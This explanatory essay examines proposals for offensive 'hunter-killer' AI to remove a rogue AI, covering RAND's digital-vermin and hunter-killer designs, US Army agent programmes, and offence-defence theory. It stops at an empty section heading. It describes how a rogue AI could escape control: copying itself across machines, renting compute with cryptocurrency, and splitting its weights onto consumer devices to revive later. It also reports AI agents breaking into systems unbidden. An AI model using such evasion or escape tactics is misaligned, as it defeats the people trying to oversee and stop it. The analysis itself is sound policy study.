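# Should governments build offensive AI to fight a hostile AI?

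## What a hunter-killer AI would be

Suppose an AI agent has escaped its developer's control. An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser and a command line, to pursue a goal over many steps without being told each one. This agent has copied itself from its developer's servers to machines in thirty countries: rented cloud servers, a university cluster, and a few thousand office computers whose owners haven't noticed. The developer switches off its own machines, but the copies elsewhere keep running. The government asks its advisers for options, and one proposes sending another AI after the copies.

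Writers on AI security call that second system a hunter-killer AI, meaning software that would spread to the machines a rogue AI occupies and remove the rogue AI. People disagree about whether governments should build it or other kinds of offensive AI. Supporters argue that only an AI could stop a hostile AI. Opponents answer that such a system would be hard to control, speed up an arms race, and weaken work on AI safety. The case above is invented, but RAND, a Californian research organisation known for its early work on nuclear strategy, has run exercises on a "robot insurgency". Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues describe them in *Infinite Potential*.

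A hostile AI is harder to stop when it has copies. Someone can cut the power to a single machine. When a system runs in many places, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or people can interrupt them too. A coordinated shutdown may still work, but it requires cooperation from whoever runs the other machines. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) says there is "no single off switch" for agents that have begun to copy themselves from computer to computer. Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system built to evade their kill switches.

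A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. Hostile AI includes both rogue AI and AI that an enemy state or group directs against others. The difference matters for the response because the people behind an enemy state's AI can understand a threat and back down. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) says a highly capable rogue AI probably would not react that way, so it recommends training dedicated teams and putting resources in place beforehand.

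Loss of control means that an AI system is operating outside human control, but published definitions differ on how severe the event must be. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, sets a fairly low threshold in its *Q&A* (2026), which requires that a model has exceeded its authorised limits so far that its operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose wording Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, reserves the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that runs on a stranger's server for a weekend and then stops might meet the Institute's definition but would not meet the Report's. The proposals for hunter-killer AI concern the extreme cases.

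### Three things called offensive AI

People use the phrase "offensive AI" for at least three things, and arguments about one often get carried over to another.

A hunter-killer AI targets software that nobody commands, on machines that mostly belong to bystanders. It succeeds only if it removes that software and leaves the machines usable. Agents that attack an enemy state's networks have an easier task in that respect, because wrecking a machine is often enough, but the enemy government can retaliate. The US Army is looking for agents that can attack enemy networks, and the project page quoted in Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) requires them to work "with minimal human oversight".

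Attacks on a rival's AI projects are different again. They target a data centre or a training run, and the AI may be perfectly obedient to its owners. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, discusses such attacks. According to a summary in the Common Dreams opinion piece *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, the paper argues that any state that openly seeks a monopoly on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will provoke sabotage by its rivals.

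All three can use offensive cyber capability, the ability to enter, disrupt or damage computer systems without their owners' permission. Sabotage can also be done by cruder means, such as explosives, but the other two require this capability. A state that built a hunter-killer would therefore have most of the parts of a weapon against other states, whatever it intended. But a state with such a weapon would not necessarily have a hunter-killer, because an agent that can break into a badly defended network may be unable to find and remove an AI that fights back.

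### RAND's two designs

The hunter-killer design comes from Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, which RAND published in November 2025. Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at RAND, assumed a worst case in which a rogue AI had spread across the world or was about to, and the authorities had already judged it a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger. He considered only responses with worldwide reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. This excluded cutting the power to a particular data centre and any attempt to deter the rogue AI or bargain with it.

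He examined electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons detonated in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools. About two of the paper's sixteen pages cover the tools. Their advantage is that they could target the rogue AI itself and leave infrastructure intact. A pulse would wreck power grids that people need, and a shutdown would at best contain the rogue AI, which someone would still have to remove.

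Vermeer defines these tools as narrow rather than general AI models, designed to have limited or no agency, meaning freedom to choose their own actions. This definition is hard to keep to.

Vermeer's gentler-sounding design is digital vermin, self-copying programs meant to use up the computing power a rogue AI needs by running pointless calculations on every machine they reach. He credits the concept to a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, who had imagined digital organisms that "went feral" and jumped out of simulations into real computers. In Vermeer's adaptation, the world's computers are an ecosystem, the rogue AI is an invasive species, and the vermin are a pest that people release on purpose. He likens the vermin to a fork bomb, an attack in which a program keeps launching new processes until the machine has no capacity left, and to cryptojacking, in which malicious software uses a victim's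 computer to mine cryptocurrency. Gruetzemacher adds that the competition for resources might also help people locate the rogue AI.

The vermin would need, at a minimum, enough offensive cyber capability to get into new systems, stay there and run processes. Vermeer thinks it reasonable to assume this capability, because the rogue AI would presumably have it too, so the technique would already exist. He notes in a footnote that this assumes the rogue has not sealed the machines it holds against other intruders. The vermin would also have to modify themselves well enough to settle in unfamiliar systems and compete with the rogue there. He doubts they could, since a sufficiently capable rogue might out-adapt them and wipe them out.

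Ideally the vermin would carry a kill switch so that people could halt them after the crisis. Vermeer treats the switch as optional, because stopping the rogue might matter more than cleaning up and because the rogue might discover the switch and use it. But a self-modifying program with no off switch, spreading through every machine it can enter, is itself close to a loss of control, though one that a government chose. The pointless calculations would also burden the hospital or water company that owns the machine as much as they burdened the rogue.

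The hunter-killer (Vermeer writes "hunter/killer AI") would remove the rogue, whereas the vermin would only crowd it. Like the vermin, it must be able to break in and stay. It also needs enough skill to disrupt, contain or eradicate the rogue, which Vermeer assumes is adaptable and has significant computing resources of its own. Vermeer also requires that the hunter-killer ultimately remain under human control or be effectively aligned with humans. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what the people responsible for it intend.

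### Strength against control

Vermeer suspects that the last two requirements may be "mutually exclusive". His argument is a few sentences long and is easier to judge with the steps laid out.

If the hunter gets in through a particular flaw, the rogue can adapt by closing that flaw on its other machines, moving, or disguising itself. A hunter with a fixed list of methods will therefore run out of them, so it has to work out new ones for itself, at the rogue's speed and on machines that its designers have never seen. Every control that people place on the hunter slows it down or reduces its options, whether that control is a pause for human approval, a list of systems it may not enter, or a limit on how far it may rewrite itself. The rogue operates under no such controls.

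If a hunter-killer AI were forbidden to touch hospital computers, a rogue AI that discovered the rule would move its copies into hospitals. Without the rule, the hunter-killer would pursue the copies there and could damage patient records and bedside machines. Every restriction that an intelligent opponent can discover creates the same tradeoff.

Removing the restrictions one after another leaves an AI that breaks into computers, copies itself, adapts and acts on its own judgement. Such an AI differs from the rogue only in its aims, and it no longer fits Vermeer's definition of these tools, which were to have little or no agency. He acknowledges the difficulty and doubts that a hunter without the rogue's "independence and agency" could compete with it.

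The "or" in the third requirement allows a hunter to be independent and still safe if it is aligned well enough to do what its makers meant even when they could not stop it. But a government would have to rely on that alignment while a rogue AI was loose, quite possibly because somebody's attempt at alignment had failed. Officials would be trusting another attempt, on a system built to break into computers. The hunter would not necessarily fail too, since the rogue might have come from a careless developer or a thief, and the hunter's makers might have done better work. They would still have no trial in comparable conditions to show that its alignment would hold.

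Vermeer considers a compromise in which a separate "guardrail" AI supervises the hunter. He doubts this would solve the problem, because guardrails strong enough to keep control might leave the hunter too constrained to compete. Gruetzemacher goes further and expects that an effective hunter "will likely need to be as unconstrained as the rogue AI". Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their opinions are not fully independent, and neither offers experimental evidence.

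The hunter might itself go rogue, or the original rogue might take it over and use it, as Joshua Keating pointed out in Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* in January 2026. He compared the plan to bringing cane toads to Australia in the 1930s to eat beetles. The toads did little to the beetles and killed a great many other animals. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Keating that he broadly agreed with Vermeer's conclusions but was even more sceptical about using AI to keep AI in check. A hunter may also lack judgement in unfamiliar situations. In Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*, William Marcellino, a behavioural scientist at RAND, says that people trust young soldiers with live ammunition partly because the soldiers know enough about the world to recognise what they should not do, and that current public AI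 lacks this knowledge.

The argument doesn't establish how much controls would weaken the hunter, and a controlled hunter could still win. A rule that each copy deletes itself after 48 hours might barely weaken it if the fight on any one machine lasts minutes, but requiring a person to approve each entry might make it lose. Vermeer claims that the two requirements may exclude each other. How far they do depends on which controls people choose and what advantages the hunter has to offset them.

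### The advantage in computing power

According to Vermeer, the hunter's advantage is hardware. It could use whole data centres that a government or company had set aside for it, while the rogue would have to get processing time by breaking into scattered devices and overcoming their defences. Vermeer thinks this advantage might outweigh the handicap of staying under control, provided that an AI's capability depends in practice on the computing power available to it.

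He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how much depends on that proviso. Suppose that controls leave the hunter with a fraction *k* of its effectiveness, and that effectiveness rises in proportion to computing power. The hunter is then more effective than the rogue when *k* times its computing power exceeds the rogue's. If controls remove nine-tenths of its effectiveness, it needs more than ten times the rogue's hardware, which a large data centre could well supply against a rogue running on a few thousand office computers. If effectiveness rises much more slowly, for example by the same fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computing power, offsetting the same handicap could take an impossible amount of hardware. Vermeer estimates neither *k* nor how effectiveness rises with computing power.

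There are decent reasons to think a hunter-killer AI would have some advantage over a rogue one. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* acknowledges that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than ordinary machines offer. A rogue would also have to smuggle out or rebuild its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On office computers, it might have to run slowly or as a smaller, weaker version of itself. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligent system would remain within the limits of computation and physics.

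The assumption that a rogue AI would have to scavenge for computing power is shakier, because a rogue with money could rent what it would otherwise have to steal. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) includes the possibility that escaped copies would spend money to increase their numbers and speed up their computations. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency converts so easily into goods and services that acquiring it is practically the same as acquiring resources such as computing power. A government could press cloud companies to check their customers and cut off suspicious ones, and over months that might shut the rogue out of most good hardware. The advantage would then come from policing the market for computing power, which is mainly a job for people and regulators rather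 than a hunter-killer AI.

Vermeer's own starting point raises a further difficulty, because the rogue AI that justifies extreme measures in his paper is highly integrated with key systems and can keep running without human maintainers. Such an AI would hardly need to search for spare processor time. A rogue that did would be weaker and at an earlier stage. A hunter might well have the upper hand at that stage, but ordinary measures, such as switching off the affected data centres, would also have their best chance of working then.

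The hunter also can't use all of its computing power on the machines where it confronts the rogue. A data centre can search for software flaws and plan thousands of break-ins at once, but the hunter has to remove the rogue over a network connection, from somebody else's computer, where the rogue may control everything the hunter sees. If the authorities cut the network to stop the rogue from spreading, they also cut the hunter off from its data centre. Vermeer suggests combining the measures by sending in the AI tools first and shutting down the internet after they have done their work. This would avoid the problem, but the rogue would have a working network in the meantime.

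The hunter must also find every copy of the rogue, which needs only one to survive. Gruetzemacher describes how a rogue could prepare by splitting its weights into pieces and storing them on ordinary consumer devices, along with a small program that monitors the news and other communications. The program would reassemble the system when it detected signs that the authorities were relaxing their emergency measures. The revived rogue might run very slowly at first, but it would have information about what had defeated it. Superior computing power helps a hunter win control of a machine, but it helps much less in finding an inactive file.

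Gruetzemacher divides the response to a rogue AI into two stages: containment, which stops the incident by cutting off the rogue's networks, data centres and power, and neutralisation, which removes the rogue before anyone restores those services. Vermeer offered his tools for containment, but Gruetzemacher thinks they are more useful for neutralisation because, unlike a network or power shutdown, they cannot immediately cut off what the rogue depends on.

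The change of role would also ease the conflict between strength and control, though Gruetzemacher does not draw that conclusion. Against a contained rogue, the hunter would have days to act instead of seconds, so people could approve its steps, confine it to one network segment at a time and inspect the results. The rogue would also have fewer places to go. This hunter would be much more modest than the one the adviser proposed, closer to a disinfection tool that technicians carry from network to network, and dormant copies of the rogue would remain its hardest problem. The only sure way Gruetzemacher can name to neutralise the rogue is to keep the containment measures in place indefinitely or replace the infrastructure, and he doubts that anyone would do either short of a near-existential disaster.

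### RAND's verdict

Vermeer concluded that, of the options he examined, those involving AI tools "appear relatively more likely to be effective", though they are "highly speculative" and "come with their own risks". He was comparing them with nuclear detonations in space and a worldwide internet shutdown, neither of which he thinks is likely to work. He did not compare a hunter-killer with local power cuts, the isolation of particular networks or better prevention, so his ranking doesn't show that one would be more effective than any of these. He told Vox that "we have only bad options left to us", and his overall finding was that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer reliable or effective solutions.

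Vermeer's method also limits his conclusions, because he reasoned from stated assumptions about a rogue AI that nobody has encountered and a hunter that nobody had built. He could estimate how many detonations an electromagnetic pulse attack would need to cover a given area, but he gives no such figures for the AI tools and says that most of the technical requirements for the vermin cannot yet be determined. Analysis of this kind can identify what would have to be true for a hunter to work, but only trials could measure how much a given control would weaken it, how much extra hardware would make up for that, and how often it would damage a bystander's machine or escape its makers' control. These trials would set one agent against another under different restrictions, and even good ones would leave some doubt about a rogue more capable than anything in the laboratory.

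Vermeer called for research to identify and evaluate more options, but did not recommend that the United States build a hunter. He also wanted governments to agree on plans with their partners before a crisis, since hasty action by one country is unlikely to be enough. Above all, he urged prevention, arguing that a crisis without an effective remedy must never be allowed to begin.

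## What governments have asked for

Within a year of Vermeer's paper, the US Army was asking companies for software with several of the abilities a hunter-killer AI would need. It wants agents that can enter a network, copy themselves from machine to machine, find a target and disable it. However, the Army has human enemies in mind, and much of its public comment on AI agents is about defending its own networks.

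### ECHOTRIBBLE

Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, runs a programme officially named the Agentic C2 (command and control) Framework Tool and codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that the Army circulated to potential contractors. According to Tom's Hardware, the command and its technology centre set the requirements and the rules of engagement. The Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, a defence nonprofit in Augusta, Georgia, deals with the vendors and academics who would design the software.

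Vendors saw a presentation of the idea on 24 June 2026. In one scenario, summarised by Help Net Security, someone loads the software onto a laptop. The software then finds other possible targets on the same network by itself and makes copies to suit an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows 11 computer. These devices run different operating systems, so an identical copy would not work on all of them. It is unclear whether programmers would prepare the versions in advance or the agent would write them as it went. If the agent only picked from ready-made versions, Vermeer's doubts about self-adapting software would remain.

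A formal request followed on 16 July on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting website. It invited short technical proposals, called white papers, for a tool that could navigate infrastructure on its own and identify and neutralise threats or targets. The nonprofit's project page adds that the agent should be stealthy and lightweight, and should work in the cloud, on contested networks and on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. According to a question-and-answer document for contractors, the missions are mainly offensive. Neutralising a target means disabling it, temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the system.

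At the start, operators can set triggers that determine what the agents attack and where. The Army wants the agents to report back as little as possible after that, and to hide any message they must send. It also wants them to erase themselves when they finish, ideally before the victim notices.

These requirements make military sense, since an intruder that sends fewer messages is harder to catch. But they also remove most of the ways an operator could notice a mistake. An operator who hears little can't call back an agent heading for the wrong machine, and may be unable to reach one inside an air-gapped network. If the agent then deletes itself, investigators will have to work out what it did from whatever damage remains. This is a version of Vermeer's tradeoff between strength and control, since closer supervision would make the agent easier to detect.

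Like a hunter-killer AI, ECHOTRIBBLE might also have to delete a program from someone else's machine. But its published requirements do not include finding every copy of the target.

Companies sent the Army 65 white papers, and it shortlisted five. Tom's Hardware links this assessment to a virtual event on 6–8 October and says funding and prototype contracts will follow. KultureGeek's *ECHOTRIBBLE* (2026), which relies on a Gizmodo report, adds that the Army selected one candidate on 8 October for a future contract. Ziua News' *Agenți AI care intră singuri în rețele* (2026) gives 23 November as the prototype date. The Army is not known to have publicly confirmed either detail. If both are right, the winner had less than seven weeks, which might be enough to adapt existing code for a demonstration but is hardly enough to build and test a weapon. It is not publicly known whether a working version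 exists.

David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that giving autonomous AI a mandate to neutralise threats was "incredibly dangerous", because AI systems had already knowingly attacked things that were not their targets. His opposition is unsurprising, since he founded Evitable, an organisation that wants a moratorium on AI development. But AI agents did break into several organisations' computers in 2026 without orders to attack anything. The Army could train its agents more narrowly than the companies trained theirs, but it would also be training them to attack.

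Hyrum Anderson, chief executive of the AI security firm Abundant, was more concerned about the systems an agent would pass through to reach its target. An enemy may have set up its command servers inside an American water utility, and an agent that goes through the utility to reach them could take the utility down too. State hackers do hide this way. Volt Typhoon, a group believed to have links to the Chinese state, worked through routers in American homes and small firms, according to Ziua News.

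Anderson's objection is harder to address with triggers, because a trigger that specifies the target does not specify the path to it. The Army could also restrict the path, but it has not said whether it will. Army Cyber Command did not respond when Biddle asked how it would keep the agents from causing unintended damage.

### Project Griffin

Project Griffin concerns attacks on the Army by somebody else's AI agents. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, has described an exercise in which technology companies considered how to respond if an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks on the military at once. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a half-day session at the Pentagon on 27 April with 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Officials told Axios that they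 wanted to learn how AI could secure the Army's networks, not how to use it offensively (*Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026).

The Army then asked industry for a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, or IRON. According to DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), IRON's agents would have to read data from the Army's network sensors, distinguish real attacks from false alarms, and send commands to security tools such as Microsoft Defender. The Army lists seven kinds of response so far, ranging from adding a temporary firewall block to patching a vulnerability.

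Administrators would set how confident the system must be before it may use each level of response. They would also have an undo function, an automatic record of everything the agents did, and a master kill switch that could stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds.

ECHOTRIBBLE's agents are supposed to leave no trace, whereas Griffin's must record every action. The Army can require these records because it owns the machines and the connections between them. It can also expect a stop command to arrive, and it can lift a firewall block that turns out to be a mistake. An operator can't count on being able to stop an agent or undo its mistakes when it is working silently inside an enemy's network, or when a hunter-killer AI is fighting a rogue AI for control of a stranger's computer. Even if Griffin works well, it will not show that people can control those systems.

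Automatic response also depends on good detection. According to The Vanguard USA, Pugh credits Panoptic Junction, the Army's existing AI monitoring platform, with a success rate of roughly 90 per cent in detecting malicious activity. That figure does not cover false alarms. If one event in ten thousand is an attack and a system wrongly flags one per cent of harmless events, it will raise about a hundred false alarms for every attack. An analyst can dismiss them, but an agent that acts on them may cut off the Army's own users.

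Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's defensive cyber work, also worries that if the agents are vulnerable, an enemy could attack them and gain another way into the Army's systems.

The Army accepted proposals for only a week and received 108. It chose ten companies, then narrowed those to two. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* names the winners as Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology and puts the pilot's combined value at $2.6 million. Pugh said the first awards would focus on taking action, within limits that a human operator sets.

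Pugh also plans a project that would use decoys to lure hostile agents away from the Army's most valuable systems and make them waste tokens, the units of text by which AI providers charge for their models. Vermeer's digital vermin were also meant to exhaust a hostile AI's resources, but decoys can stay on the Army's own network instead of spreading. They would not help against a rogue AI that did not attack the Army.

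### Humans in the loop

Army Cyber Command already runs its own AI agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of eight to ten people under a lieutenant colonel, to build and train them. By August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026), the command had 17 agent teams searching the Pentagon's network every day. Other agents served as a red team, playing the attacker to test defences. Officials call the searches "hunting", but the agents search a network the military owns, which is far simpler than pursuing a rogue AI across other people's computers.

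The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says it trains agents to the same standard as people. TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs* reports that each agent must formally qualify before it receives a mission, and that personnel review its output before assigning the next task. By October the task force had mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, and Eubank said none had strayed. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence about offensive agents. Eubank describes these agents as basic, people supervise them closely, and the command has avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of their cost. A more capable agent on an enemy's network would have many more opportunities to stray.

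On 12 October, Eubank told an Army conference that "all work right now" had a human in the loop (MeriTalk, 2026). Four days earlier, the Army had finished assessing proposals for ECHOTRIBBLE, whose project page lists minimal human oversight as a requirement. The two are technically consistent, because Eubank was describing current work and ECHOTRIBBLE may not exist yet. But he also said that staff were deciding daily and weekly what agents could do alone, and he asked how the command could reduce the guardrails step by step. He seems to regard constant human checking as a stage in the agents' training, at least for some tasks.

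"Human in the loop" can also mean different amounts of control. A person might approve every break-in, check the agent's work once a day, or just set the triggers and start the agent. Eubank described daily checks. An ECHOTRIBBLE operator who only set the triggers might still count as in the loop under a loose reading of the phrase.

US Cyber Command, which oversees cyber operations across the armed forces, has made a firmer promise. Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that it would never release a tool without a human in the loop. The command first received dedicated AI funding in 2026 and plans to use AI for both attack and defence.

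In response to fears for civilian infrastructure, Novotny also said that military rules already cover hospitals and schools, and that the command tests whether a model does what its operators intend. The rules are clear enough to someone who knows that a computer belongs to a hospital, but an agent on an unfamiliar network would have to work that out first. And testers can check only the situations they think of.

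Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point are less confident. In *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, they argue that AI agents are changing cyber operations faster than people are developing the means to deploy them responsibly. They call the result a "control deficit".

### The AI Acceleration Strategy and the Super Intelligence Force

The Army's projects follow the AI Acceleration Strategy, which the Pentagon launched on 12 January 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said it would make the armed forces "AI-first". According to DVIDS's *Speed as a Weapon*, an Army account, the strategy's instruction was to remove bureaucratic obstacles and bring AI into every domain of warfare.

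One of the strategy's seven flagship projects, Agent Network, would give commanders AI agents that analyse data and recommend courses of action. The Pentagon unveiled it in June. Help Net Security reports that its scope runs from campaign planning to the kill chain, the steps between finding a target and striking it. MeriTalk quoted Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as promising to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision". That promise is stricter than the wording on ECHOTRIBBLE's project page, although the same department is responsible for both.

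On 4 October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate policy across the government. "Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Hegseth and Vice President JD Vance are members, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is a vice-chair.

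The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal's account of the charter, says the Force will review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents. It will also recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. Officials expect industry to keep the main role in managing risks.

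The report is due around 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement, and the government may extend the Force's work. The Force does not appear to have published any findings by late November. Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* of 28 November mentions only that the Force exists and that Clayton chairs it. It is therefore too early to say whether the Force will recommend offensive AI, better defences or neither.

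### Where the pressure comes from

Military officials often cite speed. Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, a deputy chief of staff of the Army, says the Army defends its network at human speed while its adversaries operate at machine speed. Recent attacks partly support him. IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) describes ARTEX, a tool by a Chinese cybersecurity engineer that automates several stages of an attack. The FBI says some attackers using it went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. Reports have also linked ARTEX to a breach of an unclassified system that the CIA uses, though it is still unclear who carried it out or how.

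Three hours is quick, but it's enough time for a person to approve a firewall block if the alarm reaches the right one. The number of attacks is a better reason to automate. A team that can handle five intrusions in an afternoon can't keep up with the thousands in Pugh's scenario, however quickly it works.

Both arguments support Project Griffin much better than ECHOTRIBBLE. Attacking an enemy's network does little to stop an intrusion already under way unless the agent hits the computers the intrusion is coming from, which may belong to a bystander. Michael's argument about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and patch software flaws, also favours defence. In comments Defense One (2026) reported during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, he said the government should use such models to find weaknesses at rural hospitals and wastewater plants, with the aim of patching them before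 adversaries had the same ability.

The fear of falling behind applies better to offensive agents. Clayton, who had already rejected a pause in AI development, said when he was appointed that "the risk of not being first is high." Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins AI wins. Pugh argues that the Army can't let fear hold it back, because bad actors will use the technology regardless of the rules.

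Pugh is probably right about the bad actors, but his argument supports adopting AI in general and doesn't show which systems the Army needs. In these remarks, neither he nor Clayton identified an enemy weapon that only an offensive agent could counter.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a warning closer to Vermeer's scenario. According to Help Net Security, he said in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He was forecasting a capability, not predicting that a takeover will happen. His company builds such models, so he has unusual knowledge of them and a commercial interest in how powerful people think they are.

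If he is right about the timing, governments have very little time to prepare. But his warning about a swarm is not evidence that another swarm would stop it. ECHOTRIBBLE would be poorly suited to stopping one, at least as the Army has described it, because its operators must specify targets in advance and would receive little information from it while it ran.

### Whether any of these programmes targets a rogue AI

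None of these American programmes has a rogue AI as its publicly stated target. ECHOTRIBBLE is for use against adversaries' networks, and Griffin is for defence against hackers and the AI they use. The Justice Department set up its own task force by a memorandum of 13 October. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's targets as foreign states and those they sponsor, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct.

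Officials know about AI that acts without orders. Sok called the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents a "reality check" and pointed out that nobody had intended it. He then treated it as a reason to prepare for human enemies, asking his audience to think about what adversaries could do on purpose.

Griffin could still help if a rogue AI attacked the Army, because a firewall block works whether or not anyone commands the attacker. But it could not remove copies of the AI from other people's machines. The Super Intelligence Force might consider that problem when it reviews the federal response to incidents, though the published accounts of its charter don't mention it. Supporters of a hunter-killer AI can cite ECHOTRIBBLE as a sign that the Army wants some of the necessary techniques, but it doesn't show that the government has judged a hunter-killer necessary or feasible.

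A tender is also weak evidence of what AI can do. It describes what the buyer wants, and a white paper is a promise from a company that wants the contract. Griffin's $2.6 million pays for a pilot, and even if the pilot succeeds, the Army would still have to decide which actions the agents may take on their own.

Secrecy can also make the public record understate what governments are building. The Army revealed ECHOTRIBBLE's requirements because it needed outside bidders. An agency that built a similar tool with its own staff would not need to publish a notice, so a classified programme against rogue AI could exist without a public record. American tenders also don't show what China, Britain, Israel or NATO is building. ARTEX has a Chinese author, but that alone does not make it a Chinese state programme.

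## Theory: whether attack or defence has the advantage

To remove a rogue AI, a hunter-killer AI would have to break into machines the rogue was defending. Whether it could do so at a bearable cost depends on the offence-defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop the attack. In an example from Sean Lynn-Jones, a scholar of international security, a state must invest $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has invested $1 million in defence, so the balance is 3:1 and defence is cheaper. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, use a similar ratio, comparing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

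Computer networks have no territory to take, so the relative cost of attack and defence depends on what the attacker wants. In a hypothetical case, a gang might spend $20,000 stealing a hospital's patient records that would have taken $1 million of better security to protect. Sabotaging one particular scanner on the same network, on a chosen day and without anyone noticing, might cost the gang several million. The common claim that cyberspace favours attackers is therefore too broad to be very useful. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that scholars lean towards this claim but have not reached a consensus.

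When a hostile AI and a government's AI fight over other people's computers, each both attacks and defends. The hostile AI attacks when it breaks into an office computer and defends once it is inside. The government's AI then has to attack the same computer to get the hostile AI out. Making break-ins easier or harder would therefore help or hinder both AIs.

People in computer security often say that a defender must protect everything while an attacker has to succeed only once. A hunter-killer AI would use an attacker's methods but, like a defender, would have to succeed everywhere, because it has to clear the hostile AI from every machine.

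### What happens when both sides spend more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked how the balance changes as investment grows. Lynn-Jones's definition implies that it doesn't change: if $3 million is just enough to beat $1 million, $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is often wrong. Attackers can walk round a wall that covers half a border, so a wall along the whole border is worth far more than twice as much. They therefore make the balance depend on the defender's spending:

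*R* = *D* / *A*

*D* is what the defender spends, and *A* is the least an attacker can spend to reach a chosen level of success. A higher *R* means an easier attack.

Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's developers and users don't know about. Both sides search for flaws, and the defender fixes the ones it finds. The attacker can therefore use only the flaws that it has found and the defender has missed. If the software has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, the attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws:

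*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

Suppose there are 100 flaws and the two sides search equally hard. When each has found 10, the attacker can probably use 9 of its 10, because the defender has missed them. When each has found 50, the attacker can use about 25. After that the number falls, to about 9 when each has found 90 and to zero when each has found them all. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. More investment by both sides helps the attacker while the defender still has large gaps, and helps the defender once it can cover nearly everything.

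The pattern holds only if the defender can reach that point. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence can, because interceptors fired in huge numbers would get in each other's way, so more missiles on both sides would keep helping the attacker. In software, the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers add new ones. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) considers the flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible as long as people keep building it as they do now. If he is right, better tools could favour attackers for many years.

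Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that a flaw found by one side is no more likely to be found by the other. Automated tools might break this assumption by leading both sides to the same flaws. That would help the defender, because more of the flaws it fixed would be ones the attacker was about to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe had no data on how much automated searches overlap.

With AI, large searches take much less effort. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* argues that where a result is easy to check, a country may find it worthwhile to try an enormous number of times to find a single vulnerability. That would move both sides along Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve, but the argument doesn't show how far along it they are.

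The same formula can describe a hunter trying to break into machines that a rogue AI controls, with the rogue fixing flaws to keep it out. The hunter has a few ways in if both are weak and more if both are moderately capable, but none if the rogue can find and fix every flaw, however good the hunter is. Until the rogue reaches that point, better hardware would help the hunter. For example, if the machines had 100 flaws and the rogue had fixed 50, a hunter that had found all 100 would have 50 ways in. But the most capable rogue would be the hardest to reach, and that is the kind of rogue that makes people consider building a hunter.

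### Slayton's objection

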